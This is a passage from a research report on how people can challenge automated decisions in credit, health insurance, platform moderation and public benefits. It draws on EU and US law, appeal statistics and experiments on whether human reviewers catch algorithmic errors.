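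Freiesleben and colleagues treat such disagreement as a ground for reversal, but the calculation describes a randomly chosen model before anyone knows its answer. It doesn't show that a particular refusal has a 30% chance of being wrong, and most of the models in this example agree with the refusal. The disagreement is a good reason for a person to review the case, but a weaker reason to overturn the refusal.

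Discrimination can be much harder to prove than a data error. Huang and Grote give the example of a hiring system that rejects an applicant and would still do so if the applicant were white, or were a man, but not if the applicant were a white man. Checking each characteristic separately would miss this. With five characteristics and one alternative value for each, there are 31 combinations to test. An organisation that chooses which explanation to give can also choose one that doesn't reveal discrimination.

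Huang and Grote therefore propose letting people ask the model a limited number of their own "what if" questions, with help from a caseworker who knows which ones to ask. The limit matters because someone with unlimited questions could reconstruct the model or infer private data from it. Caseworkers cost money, and Huang and Grote leave open how much is acceptable.

### The legal right in Europe

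Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the example of an online credit application being refused automatically. An organisation can still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract, if the law authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automation must itself include suitable safeguards.

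Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a bank might argue that the article doesn't apply if an employee clicks "approve". The strength of that argument depends on how much the employee actually reviews.

*OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a credit-scoring case before the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), exposed another gap. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from the German credit agency SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for her data and for the deletion of entries that she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients made the decisions. The German court that referred the case saw that this could leave her unable to get an explanation from anyone, because the lender that made the decision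 couldn't explain the score, and SCHUFA, which could, denied deciding anything.

The CJEU closed this gap by treating the score itself as an automated decision when lenders give it a determining role in granting credit. Its press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), adds that the German court still had to decide whether national law validly permits such scoring. The woman had complained to the data protection authority in October 2018, and the ruling came more than five years later, which is too late for someone who needs a loan to buy a particular house. The ruling was the CJEU's first interpretation of Article 22, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), so later applicants may not have to wait as long.

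A second ruling concerned what the explanation must contain. An Austrian phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet. Her credit score was good, according to the blog post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). According to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the agency had to describe what it actually did clearly enough for her to understand which of her data it had used and how. Handing over an algorithm would not be enough. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

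The CJEU also suggested telling people how far different data would have changed the result. Huang and Grote and Freiesleben and colleagues consider this kind of explanation too weak on its own. The duty to identify the data would help Aisha more, because it would lead her to the car loan.

The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation, but it doesn't oblige anyone to reconsider the decision. Under *Article 86*, people who believe that a decision based on a high-risk system's output has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the organisation using the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right isn't limited to fully automated decisions, so it could help an applicant whose bank has a loan officer sign off every refusal.

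It is less clear when people can start using this right. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026 and delayed many of its rules on high-risk systems, including those for credit assessment, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The amended *Article 113* of the EU AI Act keeps the general application date of 2 August 2026 and does not list Article 86 among the exceptions. But the rules that classify systems such as credit scoring as high-risk apply only from 2 December 2027. Since Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, it will probably have little effect before then, although a claimant could argue that it already covers every use on the act's list of high-risk uses.

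The UK kept the GDPR in domestic law after leaving the EU, but loosened its version in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaces Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. Organisations no longer need one of the three exceptions to automate a significant decision, unless they use sensitive data such as health records. They still have to inform people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. A decision counts as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved. Because the act limits automated decisions less, protection in the UK depends more on people challenging them afterwards.

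### Whether challenges interrupt the feedback loop

Challenges could interrupt the feedback loop at the point where organisations record unchallenged outputs as correct. This would work only if the people harmed by wrong outputs notice the errors and object, someone judges their objections fairly, and the organisation corrects the system as well as the individual case.

Correcting the system can help far more applicants than correcting only the decisions that people contest. Suppose outdated records of repaid loans lead a bank to wrongly refuse 1,000 applicants. Half of them notice the error, a fifth of those object, and the bank accepts half of the objections. It then corrects 50 refusals, and the other 950 stay on record as sound. If one successful challenge instead prompts the bank to search its files for repaid loans, it can correct all 1,000.

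People don't always notice a wrong decision. Aisha knows her own debts, but the customer who was told by letter that the electricity supply had broken their television had never seen the diagnostic report. Someone who sees only their own result can hardly detect discrimination. Lyons and colleagues also cite the argument that people regard technology as more objective than humans, and so may not suspect a mistake.

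People also have no reason to report errors in their favour. An applicant who gets a loan because the bank overlooked a debt is unlikely to object. Challenges therefore give the bank a one-sided sample of its mistakes. If developers retrained the system only on successful challenges, it could become more lenient without becoming more accurate.

Objecting takes time and knowledge, which the people most affected may lack. For four years, an Australian government system known as "robo-debt" compared welfare payments with tax returns and automatically raised debts against recipients. The law required the government to prove each debt, but the government sent letters pressing people to prove they owed nothing. Lyons and colleagues report that many never contested the demand.

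A fair judgement is not guaranteed either. Huang and Grote note that admitting an error can cost an organisation trust and expose it to liability, which gives it a reason to find in its own favour. Courts and tribunals are more independent, but going to court is slow and expensive. In its submission to the Australian government, National Australia Bank warned that human reviewers may be biased and may not reach consistent results. The refusal will seem correct even to a conscientious reviewer if the file still shows Aisha's car loan and the reviewer looks at nothing else.

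The claim that successful challenges change the system is the weakest part of the argument. An Australian tribunal overturned robo-debt demands because of faults that affected the whole scheme, yet the government kept using the scheme. The government conceded that the system was unlawful and agreed to refund the payments only after a class action. Appeals can even protect a bad system. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation cited by Lyons and colleagues, found that governments had pointed to their appeals processes to resist oversight and reform.

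An organisation that wants challenges to improve its system has to set up a process for learning from them. It could record the cause of every reversal, look for other cases with the same cause and correct them without waiting for those people to object. It should also recheck a sample of unchallenged decisions. If the organisation does not want to look for its own errors, group claims and independent audits can help find and correct some of them.

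### Contesting a tool while using it

Kluttz, Kohli and Mulligan argue in *Shaping Our Tools* that professionals should be able to challenge a system's output while they work with it, instead of relying on appeals afterwards. For example, a loan officer at Aisha's bank could see which debts the 45% figure includes and test how the recommendation would change without the car loan. The system would also record the officer's disagreements.

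Kluttz and colleagues focus on lawyers who use software to find relevant documents for a court case. They fear that software developers' assumptions will quietly replace professional judgement, for instance when a law firm leaves a threshold at its default setting. They also draw on a system that assesses psychotherapists' work. Its designers recommended letting users trace each prediction back to its source and record where they disagree.

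This approach could stop errors before they reach customers and catch some that no customer would notice. A loan officer who handles hundreds of applications might see that the system counts certain debts twice, which Aisha could not discover from her own file.

But the officer has to want to look, and a handling-time target discourages that. Kluttz and colleagues concede that contestable design is a research agenda rather than a set of settled techniques, and that studies have produced conflicting results on whether explanations improve decisions.

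Liability may give professionals a reason to question their tools. Kluttz and colleagues cite a US appeals court that refused to excuse pilots who relied on the graphics of a badly designed chart and ignored its words and figures. Holding professionals liable is fair only if they have the information and time to check their tools.

Even a careful loan officer may not know that Aisha has repaid her car loan, because nothing in the file looks wrong. Huang and Grote suggest a simpler safeguard against such errors, in which the bank asks applicants to confirm that their records are correct and up to date. If the bank asked before deciding, Aisha could cross out the car loan and would not need to contest a refusal.

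## Who appeals, and what appeals change

Most people who receive an unfavourable decision never contest it, so even a fair and thorough appeals process corrects only some of a system's errors. Some of the clearest figures come from US health insurance, because insurers in one large programme must report how many requests they deny, how many denials people appeal and how many appeals succeed.

### Denied care in Medicare Advantage

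Medicare is the US public health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people. Private insurers run a version of it called Medicare Advantage. Doctors must get the insurer's advance approval, called prior authorisation, for many costly treatments, such as chemotherapy or a hospital stay. Some insurers use AI to review these requests.

According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by a US health policy research organisation, insurers denied 4.1 million requests in whole or in part that year, or 7.7% of the total. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and 80.7% of those appeals succeeded at least in part. The share of all denials that appeals reversed is therefore

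0.115 × 0.807 = 0.093, or about 9.3%.

Out of every 1,000 denials, people appealed 115. Insurers reversed 93 of these and upheld 22. Nobody challenged the other 885.

Doctors and patients choose which denials to appeal, so four in five may not be the error rate for all denials. A doctor who knows that a request was weak will probably let the denial stand, while one with a strong case and complete records has more reason to appeal. If so, appealed denials are wrong more often than the rest. But some patients with a strong case are too ill to appeal or don't know that they can. We therefore can't infer from the overturn rate how many of the 885 unchallenged denials were wrong.

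The next table shows how much depends on them, assuming that every reversal corrected a wrong denial and every upheld denial was sound.

| Share of unchallenged denials that are wrong | Wrong denials per 1,000 | Share of wrong denials that appeals corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 93 | 100% |
| 10% | 181 | 51% |
| 40% | 447 | 21% |
| 80.7% | 807 | 11.5% |

The same appeal figures fit a system that corrects all its mistakes and one that corrects about a ninth of them. The insurers themselves may also have made fewer errors than the 93 wrong denials in the first row. KFF points out that some requests may have lacked the documents needed to justify the treatment, so the insurer could have been right to deny them at first and right to approve them later, though the patient still had to wait.

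Overturn rates also vary for reasons that have little to do with how good the first decisions were. Traditional Medicare, which the government runs, requires prior authorisation for far fewer services than Medicare Advantage does. In 2022, people appealed 6.4% of its denials and won 28.7% of those appeals, so appeals reversed less than 2% of denials. Among Medicare Advantage insurers in 2024, Kaiser had the lowest appeal rate (1.6%) and the lowest overturn rate (51.0%), while Centene reversed 95.5% of appealed denials. Kaiser mostly runs its own hospitals, so its doctors may settle disagreements before they become appeals.

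KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found that in 2025 insurers overturned 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid managed care and 43% in the federal marketplace for individual insurance. Medicaid covers people on low incomes, so it is the closest of the three to a welfare benefit, but these appeals concern particular treatments, not whether someone qualifies for the programme.

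The drop from 80.7% to 67% in Medicare Advantage doesn't show that appeals became harder to win, because the 2025 figures cover only non-urgent requests to the largest insurers and leave out prescription drugs. Insurers had to publish percentages but not the number of appeals, so nobody can repeat the 9.3% calculation for 2025 from these figures.

The gap between the three markets may reflect who reviews a case after the insurer has ruled on the appeal. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, which doesn't happen in the other two markets. The US health department's inspector general has suggested that this gives Medicare Advantage insurers a reason to examine appeals more closely. A high overturn rate could therefore reflect thorough review of appeals as well as careless denials.

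Neither set of figures separates automated denials from those a person made, so they can't show whether machines deny care wrongly more often than people do. They do show how appeals work in a business that increasingly uses automation.

### Making people work for an appeal

Organisations that receive many appeals may want to discourage the hopeless ones. In *AppealMod*, Atreja, Im and colleagues (2023) tested a way to do this on r/pics, a picture-sharing community on Reddit with more than 29 million users. Volunteer moderators there can ban users, who can appeal by sending a message.

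For four months in 2022, the researchers randomly assigned users who filed appeals to either the usual process or an automated one. In the automated process, a bot sent users a form and hid their appeals from the moderators until the form was complete. Users had to explain what they had done and why, how they would behave in future and which rule they had broken. They also had to pick out which of five comments the community should allow. People who finished the form took a median of just under five minutes.

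| | Usual process | Extra questions |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals submitted | 438 | 442 |
| Appeals that moderators saw | 438 | 131 |
| Appeals that moderators granted | 48 | 42 |
| Granted, as a share of appeals seen | 11% | 32% |

The form cut the number of appeals that moderators saw to 30%, but moderators granted about as many. It also kept them from seeing most of the abuse, because users given the form abandoned 52 of their 57 appeals that an automated tool had rated as toxic.

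The last row of the table shows that overturn rates can mislead as a measure of how sound decisions are. The researchers assigned users to the two groups at random after the bans, so the bans in both groups should have been equally sound. The share of appeals that succeeded still almost tripled, because fewer people reached a moderator.

The experiment doesn't establish that the form was harmless. The difference between 48 and 42 could easily be chance, but with numbers this small, the true effect could range from about 40% fewer successful appeals to almost 30% more. The form could also have changed who succeeded without much changing the total. Moderators found the answers useful, and one said a user's stated willingness to follow the rules was enough to lift a ban. The form may therefore have led moderators to grant some appeals they would otherwise have rejected, while other users with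 equally good cases gave up.

Atreja and colleagues conclude that the users who abandoned their appeals were insincere or abusive, but 259 of the 311 abandoned appeals were not toxic by the researchers' own measure. The evidence that these were insincere is indirect. A statistical model trained on earlier appeals predicted each appeal's chance of success from its first message, and users with higher predicted chances were more likely to finish the form. Moderators never saw the abandoned appeals, so nobody knows how many they would have granted. The researchers acknowledge that the English-language form may have put off people with a different first language.

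A filter this strict would do much more damage where more appeals deserve to succeed. On Reddit, only about 11 in 100 appeals succeeded under the usual process, so letting 30 through left room for all of them. In Medicaid managed care, 47 in 100 succeeded, so a form that let only 30 through would stop at least 17 appeals that would have succeeded, even if it first removed all those that would have failed. In Medicare Advantage, at the 2024 overturn rate, it would stop at least 51.

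Benefit claimants also face different obstacles to appealing than banned Reddit users. The Reddit form asked for things that moderators wanted to know anyway, and a user who regretted breaking a rule could easily say so. A disability claimant may have to collect medical records and describe their symptoms in detail, which their illness can make harder. Someone with severe depression may have an excellent case but be unable to bring themselves to fill in the form. Effort is sludge when it screens out people for reasons like this, or because they can't afford to take time off work or assume that the office must be right.

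A benefits office could still use the questions without letting them block appeals. It could register an appeal as soon as the claimant objects, so that the claimant doesn't miss the deadline, and ask for details afterwards, with help by phone. It could also send a random sample of incomplete appeals to a reviewer. If the reviewer would have granted many of them, the office is losing valid appeals because of the questions.

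### Appeals against online platforms

Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), people can challenge a platform's decision about a post or an account without going to court, either by complaining to the platform or by taking the dispute to an independent body. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users have challenged 165 million decisions through the platforms' own processes since the law began to apply, and platforms have reversed 30% of them.

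Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, added up the platforms' reports for the second half of 2025 and found that they had reversed their decisions in 39.1% of the 45.3 million complaints with a known outcome. The rate ranged from 9.6% at YouTube to 93.5% at the shopping site SHEIN. Google Search received another 17.8 million complaints but didn't report the outcomes.

Maynard calls the reversal rate the closest thing to an error rate that platforms give themselves. It has the same weakness as the insurers' overturn rate, and a platform can also lower it by rejecting more complaints. HateAid, a German organisation that supports people who face online abuse, ran a test that partly avoids these problems because it chose what to report. *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (Arimont, 2026), a question from a member of the European Parliament, cites HateAid's finding that 24% of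 complaints succeeded in 2024 and 7.2% in 2025. HateAid campaigns on the issue and was testing content it considered illegal, so its rate doesn't describe complaints in general.

Very few users take their disputes on to an independent body. Maynard counted about one such dispute for every 3,000 complaints that platforms decided. Of the disputes that reached a decision, 85.5% went against the platform, a far worse record than platforms' own reviews suggest.

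Missing evidence may explain much of that figure. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers one of these independent bodies, which made more than 10,200 decisions in the year to March 2026. About 88% favoured the user, but in 72% of all decisions the centre found for the user by default because the platform had not sent the disputed content. When reviewers could see the content, they overturned the platform's decision 59% of the time.

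The problem is worst for account suspensions. Users submitted more than 5,000 eligible disputes about them, but the centre received enough material to judge fewer than 150. It overturned the platform's decision in 35% of those. A YouTube spokesperson told Courthouse News that the centre lacked the privacy safeguards YouTube needs to share users' data. Because the platforms decide which cases the centre can examine, even the 59% may not be typical of the disputes it receives.

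A default win may also do little for the user. The centre's decisions don't bind platforms and take 65 days on average, and the centre still lacks consistent data on whether platforms carry them out. A photographer in Czechia disputed the removal of an artistic nude in December 2025, and Facebook restored the picture the following March. Many users whose suspensions the centre overturned by default have written to say the process fell short of what they expected.

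### Whether appeals make a decision feel fairer

An organisation might offer appeals partly to make people feel fairly treated. Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020), in *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, tested this in a large online experiment about social media moderation, comparing several forms of appeal with no appeal. None of them made participants see the system as fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy, or feel more in control.

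Atreja and colleagues point out that the participants responded to invented scenarios and that nothing they wrote could change the unfavourable outcome. The experiment therefore shows only that a chance to object doesn't make a refusal feel fairer when the objection achieves nothing. People might well think better of a process that sometimes corrects mistakes.

Participants' written responses suggest another reason for the result. Besides disputing the decision, they objected to the inconsistency of the whole system, the use of automation and the purpose of moderating content. A process that can only restore or remove one post cannot address these objections. *Contestability For Content Moderation* (Vaccaro, 2021) describes later workshops in which people who had experienced problems with moderation asked for representation, better communication and more compassion.

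The finding also means that an organisation can't judge its appeals process by satisfaction surveys alone. People who lost a weak appeal may be unhappy with a sound process, and those who never learned they could appeal won't answer a survey about it.

### When challenges end or change a system

*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) collects 43 cases in which people challenged an AI system or the organisation behind it. The challengers included claimants, employees, campaign groups and regulators, and they used lawsuits, protests and complaints. The organisation abandoned the system or project in 16 cases, 7 of them in the same year as the challenge, and repaired the system in 5 others.

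These numbers overstate how often challenges succeed, because the researchers drew on news reports, a database of AI incidents and earlier studies, including one of systems that organisations had discontinued. A claimant who wrote three letters and gave up would not appear in these sources. The collection is more useful for comparing how long different challenges took.

| Case | What people challenged | Result | Years |
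|---|---|---|---|
| UK school exams | An algorithm that lowered almost 40% of A-level grades | Government returned to teachers' grades | Under 1 |
| Houston schools | Secret performance scores for teachers | District stopped using scores that teachers couldn't challenge to dismiss them | 3 |
| Missouri Medicaid | Errors in new eligibility rules | State delayed and corrected the rules | 5 |
| Arkansas home care | A tool that cut care hours for almost half of recipients | State replaced the tool and later paid damages | 7 |
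| Dutch childcare benefits | Wrongful repayment demands, with dual nationality as a risk factor | Tax authority abandoned the system and compensation began | 8 |
| Idaho Medicaid | A secret formula for care budgets | State agreed to replace it but had not finished by 2026 | More than 14 |

The British government gave way within days. The harm was obvious, everyone knew who had caused it, and teachers' grades were ready to use instead. Pi and colleagues find the same combination in other quick reversals, such as that of a Stanford vaccine plan that left front-line doctors out of the first round. Hundreds of thousands of pupils also received their results at the same time, so they could see that they were not alone, whereas people tend to learn of benefit cuts individually, by letter.

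Every benefit system in the collection either took at least five years to change or was still in dispute after five years. In Arkansas, officials defended the home-care tool as more objective than human assessors and noted that some recipients had gained hours. They also argued that recipients had to go through all of the state's own appeals before going to court, but the state's supreme court rejected that argument. The state made exceptions for individual plaintiffs while resisting an audit of the whole system. An individual appeal can therefore help one person while removing the organisation's most pressing reason to fix the system.

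In Idaho, the state claimed that its budget formula was a trade secret. The claimants then argued that the state had given them no real chance to dispute their cuts, a claim they could prove without seeing the formula. They won a settlement in 2017. In 2025, a court found the state in contempt for failing to carry out the settlement and appointed an official to supervise the work. Pi and colleagues conclude that being able to trace the harm to someone matters most at the start of a challenge, and that the power to enforce a result matters most after a win.

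Missouri handled this better by publishing its new rules for review before using them. Legal aid groups and auditors found the errors before most claimants could lose their care, so claimants did not have to be harmed first to prove the rules had errors. The process still took five years, but coverage losses after the switch were smaller than early projections.

Pi and colleagues identify other conditions that help, including a coalition of supporters and public attention. They can't tell how much each one contributes, because they chose well-documented cases and worked out the explanations afterwards. Public attention isn't enough on its own. In 2018, a few months of employee protest led Google to announce that it would not renew its contract for a Pentagon drone project, but years of protest have not ended its cloud contract with the Israeli government. The terms of that contract limit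 Google's ability to withdraw.

### Evidence as a predictor of success

In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) examined 168 legal challenges to algorithmic decisions to find what distinguishes the successful ones. The cases date from 2012 to 2025 and cover areas such as employment, credit and government benefits. Stewart recorded whether the challengers had access to evidence about the system, such as its inputs, outputs or treatment of similar people. Success meant a judgment, order or regulator's finding in the challenger's favour, or a settlement of at least $50,000.

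| | Succeeded | Failed | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some access to evidence | 101 | 8 | 31 |
| No access | 1 | 10 | 17 |

Among the cases that had ended, 93% of challenges with access succeeded, compared with 9% of those without. The only challenge that succeeded without access concerned California's unemployment benefits agency, which had locked many people out of their accounts while searching for fraud. The agency relented because of public anger and pressure from legislators, not because of evidence.

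How well the organisation explained its decision made no visible difference to whether challenges succeeded. About 94% of challenges made with access to evidence succeeded, whether the explanation was detailed or missing. All four challengers who had received a detailed explanation but had no access to evidence lost. This fits the case of Aisha, who needed the list of debts in her file as well as an explanation of the refusal.

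The link between evidence and success is probably much weaker than these percentages suggest. Lawyers avoid cases they can't prove, organisations often settle when damaging documents emerge, and judges may grant access more readily in strong cases. Stewart acknowledges this and doesn't claim that access causes success. In borderline cases, Stewart also recorded partial access if the challengers could make specific, testable claims about the system, and no access if their claims stayed general. A case could therefore count as having evidence because it was strong. Stewart coded all the cases alone, and only 11 cases without access had ended.

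Evidence also doesn't help where the law rules out a claim. Six of the eight challenges that failed even though the challengers had access were against online platforms. The challengers had examined the algorithms in detail, but a US law, Section 230, shields platforms from liability for much of what their users post.

Stewart proposes letting people test a system before they go to court. After an adverse decision, they could submit up to 50 altered versions of their case and see how the result changes. In Stewart's example, a 58-year-old job applicant scores 0.42, below the pass mark of 0.60. If she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, her score rises to 0.71. The employer would then have to justify the difference.

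This resembles Huang and Grote's proposal for limited "what if" questions, but puts the applicant rather than a caseworker in control. It could reveal faults that affect many people, since other applicants could run the same test. It would do little for someone whose file contains an error they can't see, and organisations might make their systems behave better during tests. People would need the time and confidence to use it, so the most determined appellants would probably benefit first.

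### Whether reversals reach the system that erred

For appeals to interrupt the feedback loop, an organisation has to change the system as well as the individual decision. In one case, an Air Canada chatbot gave a customer wrong information about a fare refund, and the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate the customer. Pi and colleagues report that the airline then updated the chatbot to prevent similar mistakes. One customer's challenge may have spared others the same problem, but the airline made the change only after a public ruling.

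The insurance figures show little sign of such learning. Medicare Advantage insurers reversed more than 80% of appealed denials every year from 2019 to 2024. If they had used reversals to learn which requests to approve at once, fewer easily won cases should have reached appeal, and the overturn rate should have fallen. If missing documents caused most of the reversals, insurers could have learned to ask for them before denying the request. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the mix of treatments and appellants may have changed, but six years is long enough to expect some effect.

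Insurers may have little financial reason to learn from successful appeals. Suppose an insurer wrongly denies 100 treatments that cost $1,000 each, and patients appeal 12 of the denials and win every time. If each appeal costs the insurer $200 to handle, it spends $14,400 on treatment and appeals instead of $100,000 on treatment. Some untreated patients will need more expensive care later, so the true saving is smaller. But an appeals process that few people use won't make wrong denials unprofitable, even if every appeal succeeds.

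Outsiders can't easily check whether an insurer has learned from its reversed denials. KFF notes that the 2025 rules didn't require insurers to report why they reversed a denial or which service it concerned. The federal agency that runs Medicare is testing more detailed reporting for Medicare Advantage in 2026 and expects to extend it to all plans in 2027. The added detail could show, for example, whether an insurer keeps denying the same kind of rehabilitation and approving it on appeal.

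Appeals Centre Europe's decisions already show such patterns. Its reviewers disagreed with platforms in 70% of cases where a platform had left up a post reported as hate speech. A platform could use those cases to learn which forms of abuse its systems miss. *User Appeals*, a guide from TSPA, a professional association for people who work in platform safety, also says that the text of appeals can reveal a lot about how enforcement works. Neither source shows how often platforms use appeals this way.

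Studying appeals would still provide no information about unchallenged decisions, but rechecking a sample of them would cost little. If experienced reviewers re-examined a random 1,000 of the 3.6 million Medicare Advantage denials that nobody appealed in 2024, they could estimate the share that was wrong to within about 3 percentage points.

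## When review by a person changes the outcome

An organisation can have a person examine every output before it takes effect, recheck a random sample, or reconsider a decision when the affected person asks.

The choice of which decisions to review matters because reviewers' time is limited. Suppose a benefits office issues 10,000 automated decisions a week, 5% of them wrong, and can pay for 100 hours of review. If staff look at every decision, they have 36 seconds for each, which is barely enough to open the file. If they spend half an hour on each of 200 randomly chosen decisions, they will find about 10 errors and can estimate the error rate to within about 3 percentage points, but the other 490 or so wrong decisions will still go out. If they review decisions only on request, they can concentrate on cases where a claimant has spotted a problem, but they will miss errors that nobody contests.

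Only review before a decision takes effect can entirely prevent the harm to the claimant. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) therefore describes it as potentially the most consequential kind of review.

### What the law counts as review

California's rules on automated decision-making technology apply to existing uses from 1 January 2027. They cover significant decisions about financial services, housing, education, employment and health care. According to Taft's *Reminder* (2026), a law firm's summary, a decision involves a human only if the reviewer meets three conditions:

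- The reviewer knows how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision.
- The reviewer analyses the output and any other relevant information.
- The reviewer has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

For example, Aisha's bank refused her a mortgage because its file still listed a car loan she had repaid. A loan officer who understands the 45% debt ratio and can approve her application meets the first and last conditions, but fails the second if they look only at the ratio and ignore the lender's letter saying she had repaid the loan.

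The test helps decide whether the rules apply, because they cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A bank with a qualifying reviewer could avoid the duties to notify applicants, explain the technology and let them opt out of it. This gives banks a reason to employ real reviewers, but also to describe routine clicking as review. A bank covered by the rules may still not have to offer an opt-out if it provides a qualifying human appeal.

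Colorado's law provides for review on request after the decision. Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026) reports that the state replaced its earlier AI law in May 2026 and the new requirements begin on 1 January 2027. They cover technology that materially influences a consequential decision, so a loan officer's signature wouldn't by itself exempt a refusal from the law. According to the law firm Duane Morris, the reviewer must have training and the authority to override the decision, consider the available relevant primary evidence, and not default to the system's output.

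Rules the state proposed in August 2026 would add to this. Where feasible, the reviewer would have to be someone who did not make the original decision and does not work under the person who did. Reviewers could not use automated decision-making technology for the review, and employers would have to protect them from retaliation and from pressure by senior managers. The organisation would have to respond within 45 days and, where possible, suspend the adverse decision in the meantime.

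But organisations owe this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Under the proposed rules, an organisation that refused a review would have to prove that the review wasn't reasonable, given factors such as the harm to the person, the cost and the organisation's size. A lender might argue that reviewing thousands of refusals of small loans would cost too much. Staff in high-volume services like this probably also have the least time to check outputs in the first place.

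Enforcement is on hold too. After the US Department of Justice joined a lawsuit against Colorado's original law, a court order in April 2026 temporarily barred the state's attorney general from enforcing either version of the law or investigating violations of it. The order covers violations up to 14 days after the court rules on a request to block the law, and the plaintiff need not file that request until after Colorado adopts its final rules. According to Legal 500, the order doesn't invalidate the law. So companies will have duties from January that the attorney general may be unable to enforce for some time.

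Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. After this year's amendments, the main duties for high-risk uses such as credit scoring and recruitment apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. Reviewers have to protect people's fundamental rights as well as catch inaccurate outputs. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the act names automation bias and requires the systems' providers to enable awareness of it. Awareness is a modest goal, since participants in Glickman and Sharot's research underestimated how much a biased algorithm had influenced them.

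A reviewer's involvement can mean that Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply to a decision, but few court rulings clarify how much involvement is enough. The Dutch data protection authority (AP) drafted *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) to help organisations work this out.

These tests mostly describe the reviewer's position and procedure rather than the results, so a reviewer could meet all three of California's conditions and still miss most errors. The EDPS, by contrast, calls oversight effective when it has a tangible positive effect on outcomes, such as preventing harm.

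### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Governments often allow algorithms to be used in serious decisions on the condition that a person oversees them. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents that take this approach. Twenty restrict decisions made by an algorithm alone, 14 stress that staff keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input.

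Reviewers would have to recognise when the algorithm is wrong. Organisations usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to judge its predictions, which Green considers harder than making a prediction unaided. In the research Green cites, people discounted accurate recommendations, followed inaccurate ones and often made the result worse when they departed from the advice. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct at three times the actual rate. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it, and explanations can make people trust wrong recommendations more.

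Requiring human review when reviewers can't catch a system's errors leaves the errors in place but removes an objection to using the system. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's supreme court worried that a commercial risk score might be inaccurate and biased, but allowed its use in sentencing because judges kept their discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because it found that the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score that never changes a sentence has no use. If it does change sentences, the court should have asked whether it was good enough to influence them.

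The requirement also moves blame from the people who chose the system to the staff who operate it. Detroit police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. The police chief blamed sloppy investigators, and the companies behind the technology blamed the way police had used it. Yet the chief himself had said the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators could have done better, but the department's leaders had decided to use the system.

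Green adds an objection that would hold even if reviewers were excellent. It may be wrong for a government to use a surveillance system at all, however accurate its outputs, and good reviewers would make the system harder to oppose.

The criticism that human review gives false comfort depends on the claim that reviewers can't catch most errors. If they can, relying on them is reasonable, although managers could still blame them for the errors they miss.

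### Studies in which reviewers did little good

An experiment at ETH Zurich supports the idea that review reassures people more than it helps. *Putting a Human in the Loop*, a summary on Oxford Law Blogs by the researchers Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova, describes how 292 students predicted other people's results in a maths test from short personal profiles. They could take recommendations from a statistical model or from other people. The two sources gave almost identical recommendations, and the students knew that both were equally accurate on average.

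Students preferred the algorithm 66% of the time when they had to accept the recommendation unchanged. Letting them adjust it raised this share by 7 percentage points, and they felt more confident in their predictions. But their adjustments made the final predictions less accurate, although the drop was not statistically significant for recommendations that came from the algorithm. The students were less likely to correct large errors than small ones, and they tended to make smaller adjustments when they did correct a large error.

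However, the students had only the short profile to judge by, so they could not have known that a particular recommendation was 40 places too high. The experiment is therefore better evidence about reviewers who have no separate information than about a claims handler who can open the original file.

Professionals also failed to prevent discrimination in a much larger experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each chose 12 times between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were members of the public who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay.

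Some of the professionals decided alone. Others received grades from either a "generic" AI, which considered gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans, or a "fair" AI, which ignored both. The researchers told participants which AI they had and warned that relying on the generic one could lead them to discriminate.

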